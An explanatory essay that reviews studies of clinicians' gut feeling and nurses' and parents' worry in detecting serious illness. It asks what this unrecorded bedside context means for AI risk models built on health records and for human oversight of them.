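# What clinicians notice that AI models are not told, and what it means for human oversight

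## What people at the bedside notice and the record leaves out

Clinicians and families often judge that a patient is seriously ill from signs that are not in the chart, such as the patient's colour, the sound of a cry, or a change from the patient's usual behaviour. Researchers have studied these judgments for decades under names like gut feeling, intuition and nurse worry. The judgments also matter now that hospitals are adopting AI models that estimate a patient's risk, or suggest a diagnosis, from the electronic health record. These models use only the data they receive, so they miss unrecorded context, which is information that a person on the scene has but the data do not include. Unrecorded context makes human oversight harder to arrange, because a person who disagrees with a model may be wrong or may have noticed something missing from its data.

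In 2003 researchers in Flanders, Belgium, interviewed the parents and doctors of 18 children in hospital with serious infections (Van den Bruel, Bruyninckx and colleagues, 2005, *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection*). One was an eight-month-old boy with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. His parent said he was normally cheerful but had stopped laughing, "and that's why I knew there was something wrong". A paediatrician who had admitted an eight-month-old with sepsis, very probably the same boy, remembered a pinching cry and little else, and said "He didn't seem very sick." Some of the boy's measurements were abnormal, and nearly every child in the group had a fever above 39°C. But many children with harmless viruses have fevers that high, and the textbook signs that might have told them apart were often missing. None of the children with pneumonia had the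 chest sounds that doctors listen for.

The case is harder without the fever. Every measurement is then in the normal range, but a parent says that this illness is different from the others. Software that reads the measurements finds nothing abnormal, while the parent's one observation is based on eight months of comparison.

### Why a cue goes missing

A cue like the lost laugh can fail to reach a model for three reasons, and they call for different remedies.

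No instrument measures some of what people notice at the bedside. An ordinary ward can measure temperature, pulse and oxygen level, but not pallor or the fact that a child isn't laughing. The Flemish interviews include many such cues. A general practitioner said of a two-year-old with pneumonia that "she let herself be examined too easily". Parents described moaning, shrieking, and a child lying with his eyes closed who still answered questions. Most of these cues are comparisons with how the child usually is, so even a camera over the bed would miss part of them unless it had also recorded the child when well.

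Sometimes a person notices a cue and does not write it down. One general practitioner found it odd that a mother had rung back within a few hours, because she normally coped with days of fever without calling. Whether a remark like that reaches the notes depends largely on how seriously the doctor takes it. *Physicians' appraisal of parental concerns* (2025), an interview study, lists the doctor's own fatigue and whether the parent has several children among the factors that affect how seriously doctors take such concerns. Nurses sometimes hold back too. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 articles, cites research in which many nurses did not call the hospital's rapid response team although they were concerned and knew that the patient met the criteria.

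Sometimes the cue is in the record but the model does not receive it. Many models take a fixed list of inputs that excludes whatever a nurse typed in a comment box. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines a nine-input risk score for bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors who decide whether to admit the same patients weigh many other things, including what the patient tells them.

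Developers can fix this last problem by giving the model more of the record. When people keep cues to themselves, a hospital can add a field or a prompt, or make it safer to speak up. When no instrument exists to measure a cue, someone has to look at the child and describe what they see, and that description still has to get into the record. A missing cue makes a model's predictions worse only if the recorded data don't already contain the same information. For example, if the record already shows that a child has a racing pulse, adding that the child is pale may help very little.

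### The terms and the measures

Vital signs are routine measurements such as heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level. An early warning score is a number computed from patient data to flag patients who may be deteriorating. Britain's National Early Warning Score 2 gives each measurement points according to how far it is from normal, then adds them up. With the score used in Queensland, Australia, a total of 3 may prompt the nurse to repeat the measurements within an hour, and a total of 8 calls for an emergency response. Byrne and colleagues note that some hospitals also put a "worried" criterion on the chart, so that a nurse can summon help while every vital sign is still normal.

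People use the terms for human judgment loosely. Here, a gut feeling is a clinician's sense that something is wrong without being sure why, and a clinical impression is a judgment of severity that the clinician can explain from the history and examination. A doctor can therefore have the impression that a child is mildly ill but a gut feeling that this is wrong. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, asked doctors to record the two separately for 3,890 Flemish children.

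General practitioners seem to recognise the idea. A panel of 27 from the Netherlands and Belgium agreed on a description of a "sense of alarm", an uneasy feeling that something is wrong despite a lack of specific indications. They also described a "sense of reassurance", in which the doctor feels secure about how to proceed even without a firm diagnosis. *Consensus on gut feelings in general practice* (Stolper, Van Royen and colleagues, 2009) also lists the statements the panel rejected. One described alarm as a feeling that the doctor cannot express in specific terms. The panel may have objected to other claims in that statement, but the rejection hints that doctors do not consider their alarm impossible to put into words.

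Worry, finally, is a nurse's, parent's or carer's stated concern that a patient is getting worse. Because the person has said it, a colleague could record it, whereas a gut feeling can go unspoken. Researchers usually ask parents whether this illness is different from earlier ones.

Researchers mostly measure how informative these judgments are with the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds that a patient has the illness. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 feverish children have a serious infection. The parents of 6 of those 10 say that the illness is different, and so do the parents of 99 of the other 990. The finding is present in 60% of the seriously ill children and 10% of the rest, so its likelihood ratio is 6. Before anyone asks the parent, the odds of serious infection are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. If the parent says the illness is different, the odds rise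 to 6 to 99, a probability of just under 6%. The finding is informative, but 99 of the 105 parents who say this have a child without a serious infection.

A sign can also be common among the sick and still be of little use to a doctor. At a children's emergency department in Riga, parents called the illness different or more severe for 38 of 46 children with serious bacterial infections and for 67 of 114 children without one. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, reported a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which means the parents' description only slightly raises the odds of such an infection.

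Early warning scores and AI models give each patient a graded number, and the usual measure of their performance is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients on a ward deteriorate, with scores of 7 and 3, and three do not, with scores of 5, 2 and 1. There are six possible pairs of one deteriorating and one stable patient, and the deteriorating patient scores higher in all but one (3 against 5), so the AUROC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Most people would call that good, even though one deteriorating patient ranks below a stable one. The AUROC summarizes the whole ranking, so it does not show which patients the score misses or whether someone at the bedside could have identified them.

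### Tacit knowledge and the broken leg

Two older ideas stand behind most of this research, and they pull in opposite directions.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is the human face. A person can recognise a friend at a glance, even though any description they could give of the friend would also fit many strangers. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi explains that someone who recognises a face attends to it as a whole and relies on its details, but cannot attend to the details at the same time. Diagnosis is another of his examples. Students can learn lists of symptoms from a textbook, but the lists are useless until they learn to apply them at the bedside.

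If Polanyi is right, a longer form will not capture everything a good nurse notices, because the nurse cannot put all of it into words. But he did not think the details were lost for good. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and researchers did something similar in the early 1990s with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how, so the researchers took them through particular incidents step by step and drew out a range of cues. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The cues later became a training programme for new nurses. So the nurses could describe at least part of what they noticed once someone asked in the right way.

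Tacit knowledge explains why a true perception might go unrecorded, but it does not show that a given perception is true. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did better in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. One reason is that people who see the same case twice often judge it differently. In a later study, 29 clinicians classified patients from personality test profiles, and a researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. The formulas were nearly always more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

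Meehl nonetheless described a case in which a person should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. A sensible forecaster who learned this would abandon the 90% estimate. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone can verify one, and everyone knows that someone who has just broken a leg is unlikely to go out that evening.

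Meehl warned that people see too many "broken legs," exceptional facts that justify overruling a formula. In an invented example, a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases, and 3 of its 10 errors involve a true broken leg. A person who overrules it only in those 3 cases gets 93 right. Another person overrules it in those 3 and in 9 more that only look exceptional, where the formula was right. That person gets 84 right, fewer than the formula alone, despite having real knowledge that it lacks.

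A parent's remark that a baby has stopped laughing is much less definite evidence than a fracture, because many children with a cold don't laugh either. It seems reasonable to count the remark as evidence, but not to let it settle the matter alone. Someone still has to measure its likelihood ratio.

### When an intuition deserves trust

Polanyi's nurses and Meehl's clinicians were both experienced professionals, so experience alone cannot explain the difference between them. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked on this problem together. Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as a kind of recognition, in which a nurse sees that an infant is ill much as anyone might see that a friend is tired.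 In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that recognition becomes a skill under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have enough opportunity to learn them through practice with good feedback.

Bad feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true. People also can't rely on feeling certain, because a confident intuition feels the same whether or not it comes from skill. Kahneman and Klein add that nurses and physicians are expert at some of their tasks and not at others, so it makes little sense to ask whether "clinical intuition" is reliable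 in general.

The people around a sick child meet the two conditions to different degrees. A neonatal nurse watches many infants for whole shifts and learns within days which of them had an infection. A general practitioner rarely sees serious infection, and may never hear what happened to a child sent home with a diagnosis of a cold. Parents have watched one child every day and know better than anyone what is normal for that child, but few of them have ever seen sepsis. By this standard, a parent is much better placed to judge that a child's condition is unusual for that child than to judge that it is serious.

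### What a supervisor can check

A physician who supervises a model's risk estimates using only the data the model received can catch errors of reasoning, such as giving too little weight to a rising pulse or treating an obvious typing error as a real temperature. But with only that data, the physician can't tell when a missing fact has made an estimate wrong. If one infant is laughing and another is limp but their records are identical, even an experienced physician who rereads the records can't tell them apart. At most, the physician can notice that the record doesn't describe how the child is behaving and ask someone who is in the room.

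## Cohort studies of doctors' gut feeling

Researchers who want to know whether a doctor's unease predicts illness have to record it before anyone knows the outcome, because a doctor who has learned that a child had meningitis will tend to remember having been worried. In a cohort study, doctors note what they feel about each patient at the end of the consultation, and the researchers then wait to see who is seriously ill. The results can still be hard to interpret, because the doctors are free to act on their feelings, which can change what happens to the patient, and because a feeling that predicts illness may be a response to something already on the chart.

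### Six children in Flanders

In 2004, Van den Bruel and colleagues recruited 3,890 Flemish children through general practitioners and community paediatricians. Each child had been ill for at most five days. The doctor marked a clinical impression of serious illness as present or absent, and a gut feeling as present, absent or unsure. The researchers counted "unsure" as present. An illness counted as a serious infection if it kept the child in hospital for at least 24 hours and met set criteria, such as a shadow on the chest X-ray for pneumonia. A panel that did not know what the doctors had felt made the final decision on which illnesses qualified. Only 21 children had a serious infection, including 12 with pneumonia and 6 with kidney infections.

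A gut feeling matters most when it contradicts the doctor's assessment. The doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of them later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had recorded a gut feeling about two of those six, and about 44 of the 3,363 children who had no serious infection.

Doctors had the gut feeling about 2 of the 6 children with a serious infection (33.3%) and 44 of the 3,363 others (1.31%). Dividing 33.3 by 1.31 gives a likelihood ratio of about 25.5, which is very high for a sign that is free to collect. The odds of serious infection before considering the feeling are 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Multiplying by 25.5 brings them to about 1 to 22, a risk of just over 4%. The counts give the same risk directly, since 2 of the 46 children who prompted a gut feeling had a serious infection.

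The absence of a gut feeling was much less informative. Of the 3,323 children who prompted none, 4 had a serious infection, so the risk fell only from 0.18% to 0.12%. (Van den Bruel and colleagues round these figures to 0.2% and 0.1%, which makes a drop of about a third look like a half.) Most of the children the doctors had misjudged gave them no uneasy feeling.

These findings depend on only six children, and the 95% confidence interval for the likelihood ratio is wide, from 7.9 to 82. If the doctors had felt uneasy about one of the six instead of two, the ratio would have been about 13. If they had felt uneasy about three, it would have been about 38. Even a ratio of 7.9 would make unease a useful sign, but 25.5 is only a rough estimate.

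Van den Bruel and colleagues want a gut feeling to lead to a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and careful instructions to the parents on what to watch for. They don't propose sending every such child to hospital. The steps they recommend require few resources, which seems right for a risk of 4%.

They also looked for what had triggered doctors' gut feeling about children who did not seem seriously ill. With the child's other symptoms held equal, the odds of a gut feeling were about 27 times as high when parents were concerned that this illness was different. Drowsiness, not laughing and a change in breathing each multiplied the odds by three to five. A history of convulsions multiplied them by about 80, though the confidence interval ran from 6 to more than 1,000. Temperature made no difference, which surprised the researchers.

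The researchers had told the doctors beforehand that a gut feeling might come from a mother who seemed unusually anxious, so the instructions may have created part of the link between parents' concern and doctors' gut feeling. Even so, much of what doctors report as their own intuition about a child probably starts as something a parent noticed. Australian researchers have since studied parents' concern itself on a large scale.

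Doctors did not refer nine of the 21 seriously infected children at first contact, but they had a gut feeling about four of those nine. One was a five-year-old with a temperature of 36.9°C who was drowsy, vomiting and not laughing. The doctor's working diagnosis was a stomach virus and a cold, but he or she also felt that something was wrong, and the child turned out to have a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels. Another child, a two-year-old with a temperature of 40°C, prompted no gut feeling. The doctor had correctly suspected a kidney infection, and a doctor who can already name the illness has no unexplained worry to report.

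### A larger study in England

A larger study of children in England, which examined a similar question, did not reproduce the Flemish result. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children who came to 244 general practices with a cough and a respiratory infection. The doctor or nurse practitioner filled in a long form about the child's symptoms and examination, then answered yes or no to whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong.

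Clinicians reported the gut feeling for 1,706 children, or 20%, compared with 3% in the earlier Flanders study. Within 30 days, 1.8% of these children were admitted to hospital with a respiratory infection, compared with 0.7% of the rest. Calculated from the counts, the likelihood ratio is about 1.9 and the odds ratio (the odds of admission with the feeling divided by the odds without it) is 2.47.

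The researchers then adjusted for the other information on the form, in effect comparing children of similar age with similar findings, such as wheezing, vomiting or a high temperature. Among such children, those who had also prompted a gut feeling were hardly more likely to go into hospital, and the odds ratio fell to 1.11, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.89. The other outcome, a return visit with evidence that the illness had got worse, differed little between the groups even before adjustment (5.0% against 4.2%).

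The feeling was much more closely linked to what the clinicians did. They prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children who gave them a gut feeling and to 26% of the others, and the difference remained large after adjustment for how ill the child seemed. Turnbull and colleagues suspect that some clinicians overvalue the feeling in children with coughs and use it in place of symptoms and signs they could assess directly.

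### Alarm and reassurance in Riga

Urbane and colleagues studied 162 feverish children at the Riga emergency department, 46 of whom had a serious bacterial infection. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of those 46 children and 19 of the other 116, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. "Modest predictor" would be a fairer description of the feeling than Urbane and colleagues' "not significantly predictive", because the ratio's confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.1 and so excludes 1, the value at which a sign carries no information. The ratio was higher for certified paediatricians (4.9) than for trainees (2.4), but with so few children the difference could be due to chance.

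The Riga doctors also reported feeling reassured about 44 of the 116 children without a serious bacterial infection, but only 2 of the 46 who had one. Reassurance had a likelihood ratio of 8.8 for the absence of serious infection, with a wide interval from 2.2 to 34.8. Feeling reassured differed from merely not feeling alarmed, since nearly a fifth of the children who did not alarm the doctor had a serious infection, compared with about 4% of those who reassured the doctor.

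Two of the 46 children who reassured a doctor in Riga had a serious infection, coincidentally exactly the same numbers as for the Flemish children who alarmed a doctor after an otherwise reassuring assessment. The risk was the same despite the doctors' opposite feelings because the baseline risk was 28% for the Riga children and 0.18% for the Flemish children. A hospital that copied a rule about gut feeling from one setting to the other could badly misjudge a child's risk.

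The 28% partly reflects how the researchers recruited families. Those waiting for blood results had time to fill in the questionnaire, while most of those with mildly ill children went home. Reassurance might look less impressive among all the feverish children who are brought in.

### Why the results differ

The table sets the counts side by side. The studies did not count the same outcomes, so the risks are only roughly comparable.

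| Study and group | Children who prompted a gut feeling | Risk with the feeling | Risk without it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, all children | 3% | 10.8% | 0.2% | 22.4 |
| Van den Bruel and colleagues, children judged not seriously ill | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.1% | 25.5 |
| Turnbull and colleagues, admission within 30 days | 20% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.9 |
| Urbane and colleagues | 26% | 55% | 19% | 3.1 |

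The clinicians meant different things by the term. Turnbull and colleagues' instructions defined a gut feeling as a sense that the illness might be more serious than it appeared, but the sign most strongly linked to it was crackling in the lungs, which clinicians heard in 53% of the children who gave them the feeling and 10% of the others. A clinician who hears crackles through a stethoscope has a specific reason for concern, so most of the English answers were probably clinical impressions rather than gut feelings. In Riga, doctors found the distinction between the two so confusing that the researchers dropped it from the questionnaire.

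Turnbull and colleagues tried to check this by looking at 242 children whose clinician reported a gut feeling but gave a severity score of 2 or less out of 10. These children were not clearly more likely than others to be admitted to hospital (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.38 to 4.13). The test is weak, because at the study's overall rate only about two of the 242 would be expected to be admitted. Still, chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference from the Flemish result, since the English interval ends at about 4 and the Flemish one starts at about 8. The two studies' definitions also match less closely than they seem to. Turnbull and colleagues note that the feeling occurred in about 3% of children in both studies, but the Flemish 3% covers every gut feeling. Those that contradicted the doctor's impression made up 1.4%.

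The difference in outcomes seems at least as important. The English researchers counted any hospital admission for a respiratory infection. The hospitals' diagnoses were mostly conditions such as bronchiolitis, viral wheeze and croup. Only 1% were pneumonia, compared with more than half of the Flemish cases. Children with croup or a bad wheeze are admitted because they have visible trouble breathing, which doctors can spot without intuition, so a feeling about something hidden would add little.

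Both results are also harder to interpret because clinicians acted on their gut feeling. If antibiotics kept some of the English children out of hospital, the feeling would look less accurate than it was. Turnbull and colleagues doubt that this explains much, and cite two studies in which antibiotics did not reduce admissions for such infections. In Flanders, the bias probably made the feeling look more accurate than it was. Doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and a child who reaches a hospital is more likely to have the X-ray that reveals pneumonia and to stay the 24 hours that the definition required. Van den Bruel and colleagues reply that the feeling was just as informative among the children whom doctors judged not seriously ill and so did not refer at first. This finding helps answer the concern, but it rests on the same six cases.

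### What the form already held

The last explanation, that the two research groups held different things constant, matters most for AI models. In Flanders they compared children about whom the doctor had reached the same overall judgment, and found that a gut feeling still separated the sick from the well. In England they compared children with the same individual findings, and the feeling added almost nothing. Both results can be true. A doctor may notice that a child is pale and breathing hard, give this too little weight in the overall judgment, and still feel that something is wrong. The feeling then corrects the judgment, but the information behind it was available to anyone who had recorded the pallor and the breathing.

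The English form supports this reading. Turnbull and colleagues could predict which children would prompt a gut feeling, with an AUROC of 0.82, from five symptoms that parents reported, eight examination findings and the clinician's years of experience. The symptoms included low energy, and the findings included pallor and recession, where the skin pulls in around the ribs with each breath. In Riga, doctors had ticked at least one standard warning sign, such as drowsiness or an ill appearance, for 21 of the 23 children they were right to feel alarmed about.

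None of these cues is a vital sign, but all of them could be recorded in a tick box. In *Clinical prediction models for serious infections in children*, Bos, De Burghgraeve and colleagues (2023) applied several existing prediction tools to 8,211 acutely ill Flemish children. A score built on vital signs and similar measurements identified only 32% of those with serious infections. A model with 26 inputs, several of them from the history, reached an AUROC of 0.80 for pneumonia. The two figures measure different things, and Bos and colleagues had to approximate some of the inputs to both tools, but the vital signs alone clearly left out a good deal that doctors had been able to record.

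There are several reasons to interpret this cautiously. Clinicians ticked these boxes on a research form, and a busy doctor's ordinary note on a child with a cough may not mention pallor or energy. The same clinicians reported the gut feelings, and an uneasy doctor may listen harder for crackles. Parents' sense that this illness was different was the most common strong trigger in Flanders, but the English form did not ask about it. The interval also reaches 1.89, so the feeling may still have some value of its own.

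The recorded cues did not fully explain gut feeling in any of the studies. In Flanders, all the symptoms, examination findings and parents' concerns together explained only about a third of the variation in which children prompted one. Doctors may also have noticed real signs that the form didn't record. Differences between doctors surely explain some of the remaining variation, since the English clinicians varied in how readily they reported a gut feeling even when the children had similar findings.

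### Making the feeling part of a rule

A doctor can also record the feeling itself. Van den Bruel and others used the Flemish data from 2004 to build a decision tree that has four questions, answered in order. Does the doctor feel that something is wrong? Is the child short of breath? Is the temperature 40°C or more (39.95°C in the original)? Is the child between one and two and a half years old, with diarrhoea? A yes to any question marks the child as possibly having a serious infection.

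*Validating a decision tree for serious infection* (Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues, 2015) tested the tree on 8,664 new episodes of illness in 2013 and 2014, from the same cohort that Bos and colleagues later used. In general practice the tree caught all 11 serious infections, but with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 72%. None of the 11 was sepsis or meningitis. With the cut-off at 40°C, the tree flagged 17% of the children, and 98% of those had no serious infection. Doctors had missed 4 of the 11 infections at the first visit, so the tree might have improved on their decisions.

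It is hard to say how much gut feeling contributed to this success. Gut feeling alone was present in more than 80% of the 11 cases, compared with 62% in the 2004 study, but the other three questions were included to catch cases it missed. The tree also worked less well where sick children were more common. In hospital emergency departments it missed about three in ten cases of sepsis and meningitis, and no adjustment of its thresholds made it safe to rely on there. Verbakel and colleagues recommend using it only in general practice, to rule out serious infection, with a quick second test for the many children it flags.

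The tree is a useful precedent for an AI model because it takes a person's unexplained judgment as an ordinary input, alongside a thermometer reading, without anyone first having to work out where the judgment came from.

### Gut feeling about cancer

Cancer, too, is uncommon among the patients a general practitioner sees, but the doctor often knows the patient well. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer* (Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 12 studies and pooled the four that could be combined. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling (odds ratio 4.24, interval 2.26 to 7.94). Results varied across the four studies more than chance would explain. The outlier was a Danish study of patients whom doctors had already referred for urgent tests. The other three had similar results, with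 an odds ratio of about 5.4. In those three, between 3% and 6% of patients who prompted the feeling had cancer, compared with roughly 1% or less of the others.

In these studies too, doctors test more when they suspect cancer. In a Norwegian study in the review, doctors investigated 89.5% of patients when they had a gut feeling about cancer and 30.6% when they did not. Most cancers are eventually diagnosed, but a study with a short follow-up will find more of them in the patients doctors chose to test. "Gut feeling" in these studies also includes suspicion based on obvious symptoms, especially unexplained weight loss.

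The interviews in the review reveal more about unrecorded context. Doctors described noticing that a patient sat or spoke differently, or had come in unusually often. One described a change of skin colour in patients with ovarian cancer, a "magnolia" shade distinct from ordinary anaemia, and said you had to know the patient to see it. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that doctors rarely record such cues. Some deliberately left their gut feeling out of referral letters because they expected specialists to dismiss it, and a few said specialists had rejected referrals based on gut feeling for patients who later proved to have cancer. Denmark, by contrast, accepts a gut feeling as a reason for referral to its pathway for vague but worrying symptoms.

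A more recent Spanish study has the clearest data on how often these feelings occur. In *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value* (Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues, 2022), 155 general practitioners filled in a standard questionnaire after seeing adults with a new complaint. The doctors felt alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. Within two months, 12% of the patients who had alarmed them were newly diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease, compared with about 2.5% of those who had reassured them. The likelihood ratio for alarm was 2.8, close to the Riga figure for children. Only nine patients had been diagnosed with cancer after six months, so the result is about serious disease in general.

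Unlike in the English study, the association in the Spanish study remained after adjustment, with an odds ratio of 5.3. But Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues adjusted for much less. They reduced all the patient's possible cancer symptoms to one yes-or-no item, so the doctors' alarm could still reflect which symptoms the patient had and how many.

Doctors also felt alarm more often when the consultation was not in their own language (30% against 20%). This seems more likely to be because doctors are uneasy when they can't follow a story properly than because the patients were sicker. If so, part of the alarm is a response to the conversation rather than the disease.

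It is unclear whether experience makes these feelings more accurate. In a Dutch study in the review, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years' practice had cancer, against 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors. This may simply be because older doctors have older patients. In Flanders, experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings about children and were no more accurate. Feedback, which Kahneman and Klein emphasise, may partly explain the different findings, since a doctor who refers someone with suspected cancer usually hears the result.

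### Emergency physicians, sepsis scores and models

Researchers in emergency medicine have also compared doctors with scores and with a model. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis*, Knack, Scott and colleagues (2024) asked physicians in an American emergency department how likely it was that a critically ill patient had sepsis. Fifteen minutes after the patient arrived, the physicians marked their estimate on a line from 0 to 100. "Gestalt" is the usual term for such an overall judgment, which mixes gut feeling with clinical impression. The study did not try to separate the two.

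The physicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.90 across 2,484 encounters, 275 of which ended with a hospital diagnosis of sepsis. Four standard scores, calculated from the data available at the same moment, had AUROCs of 0.66 or 0.67. Knack and colleagues also fitted a regression model to their own patients using LASSO, which keeps only the most useful variables, and that model had an AUROC of 0.84.

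The weakest part of the study is that it defined sepsis by a code in the discharge record, which can include infections that patients caught days after arriving. Morgenstern (2024), in *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, points to ten patients whom the physicians had rated as unlikely to have sepsis but whose records later carried the code. He suspects that most of them developed sepsis later in their stay, and all ten received antibiotics in the emergency department anyway. Counting such cases as missed diagnoses makes the physicians look less accurate than they were. The code can also make them look more accurate, because a physician who suspects sepsis writes it in the notes and treats for it, and the colleagues who settle the final diagnosis read those notes.

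The scores were also at a disadvantage. The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast on which Morgenstern discussed the study, reports that at 15 minutes only 7% of patients had all the data for one of the scores and 2% for another. Some of the scores were not designed to identify sepsis on their own, since the diagnosis also requires a clinician to judge that there is an infection. The physicians worked in a department that returned blood results within 15 minutes, and a researcher was present asking about sepsis, which may have prompted them to consider it.

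The outcome problem is smaller in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues, 2025). Physicians in Basel, Switzerland, rated the chance of a bacterial infection in 444 adults with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs, before any blood results came back. When laboratory cultures did not settle the diagnosis, experts who had not seen the ratings decided from the patient's file. The physicians' ratings had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for the National Early Warning Score and 0.76 for C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation.

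However, the physicians and the early warning score were about equally good at predicting who would die within 30 days, at 0.84 and 0.83. Of the 29 patients who died, the physicians had judged 12 unlikely to die. This split makes sense because the vital signs that the score adds up measure how ill someone is but carry little information about the cause. A racing pulse looks the same whether it comes from pneumonia or from a clot in the lung, but a physician who has heard about three days of fever and green phlegm can tell which is more likely. The score leaves out that history, although in Basel a triage nurse had already written it down.

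These results seem to reverse Meehl's finding that formulas beat clinicians, perhaps because the formulas were different. Meehl's were mostly built to predict the outcome in question, while the sepsis scores mainly measure severity, and these patients were all severely ill. When Knack and colleagues fitted a simple formula to sepsis itself, using only the first 15 minutes of data, it closed about three quarters of the gap between the scores and physicians.

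Stronger models exist. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes one for emergency departments with an AUROC of 0.93. *Recent advances in early screening and diagnosis of sepsis*, a 2026 review, cites a pooled figure of 0.89 for machine-learning models that predict sepsis three to four hours ahead. Both reviews compare the models with standard scores. The patients and definitions differ from those in Knack and colleagues' study, so we cannot conclude that a model with an AUROC of 0.93 would beat physicians who scored 0.90. Part of some sepsis models' accuracy also comes from the tests and treatments that doctors have already ordered.

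Even if physicians predicted outcomes better than a model in a fair comparison on the same patients, the result would not show why. The physicians may have noticed something missing from the model's data, or they may have made better use of data that both had. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to give the physicians' ratings to a model that already makes good use of the record and see whether its predictions improve.

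## Cohort studies of nurses' and families' worry

Dutch researchers have run a modest version of that test, with nurses instead of physicians and an early warning score instead of a full model. They first needed a measure of worry that nurses could record for every patient on every shift, including patients they weren't worried about.

### Turning worry into a measurement

Nurses use "worry" to mean more than a hunch. Byrne and colleagues conclude from the articles they reviewed that worry starts from knowing the patient and involves assessing, sensing, recognising and processing. For example, a nurse feels for a pulse and listens to the breathing, senses that something is off, notices that a usually boisterous patient is sombre or that a recovery has stalled, and compares all of this with past cases.

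Nurses worry partly because of patients' vital signs, so researchers have to compare patients with similar vital signs to show that worry adds information.

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies and gathered 170 descriptions of what worries nurses. They merged synonyms into 37 signs and sorted these into ten groups. Nine of the groups make up the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS).

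| Indicator | Examples of what worried nurses |
|---|---|
| Breathing | Noisy breathing, not finishing sentences, needing more oxygen to keep the same reading |
| Circulation | Pale, grey, clammy or cold skin |
| Temperature | Shivering fits, fever |
| Mentation | Lethargy, confusion |
| Agitation | Restlessness, anxiety |
| Pain | New or increasing pain |
| Unexpected trajectory | No progress, swollen abdomen, nausea, bleeding |
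| Patient feels unwell | Feeling "not right", a sense of impending doom |
| Nurse's own observation | Changed behaviour, a look in the eyes |

The tenth group, "knowing without a rationale", covered gut feelings and sixth senses. It is not one of the nine indicators, but nurses who use the score also answer yes or no to whether they are worried, so they can still report a worry they cannot explain.

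The review also hints that some of nurses' reasons for worry go unrecorded. In interviews, nurses described nearly all of the ten groups. But three groups never appeared when other researchers analysed emergency calls that nurses had made because they were worried: the patient's own statement of feeling unwell, the nurse's impression of how the patient looked, and knowing without a rationale. It seems likely that nurses who call for help give the reasons they expect a doctor to accept, and that their other reasons are not written down. A less likely explanation is that these three never prompt a call on their own.

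The Dutch hospital that tested the score included the form in its electronic nursing file. Nurses filled it in once per eight-hour shift, or as soon as they felt worried, according to a thesis quoted in *DENWIS*, an online discussion among people who design health records. *The content validity of the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score (DENWIS)*, a master's thesis from Utrecht, concluded that the developer should revise some of the items.

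### What worry adds to vital signs

*Capturing early signs of deterioration* (Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues, 2017) reports on a Dutch cohort of 3,522 adults on three surgical wards. Of these, 102 deteriorated badly: 97 had an unplanned transfer to intensive or high-dependency care, and 5 died unexpectedly.

The nurses' judgment alone did slightly worse than the early warning score, which is based on vital signs. The AUROC was 0.81 for the yes-or-no answer about worry, 0.85 for the nine indicators together, and 0.86 for the early warning score. Combining the indicators with the early warning score raised the AUROC to 0.91, which means the share of patient pairs ranked wrongly fell from about 14 in 100 to about 9.

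So the nurses had noticed something that the vital signs did not contain. Some of it might still have been elsewhere in the record, such as in laboratory results, pain scores or nursing notes, which a model could also read. Weights fitted to only 102 events will also usually perform slightly worse on new patients.

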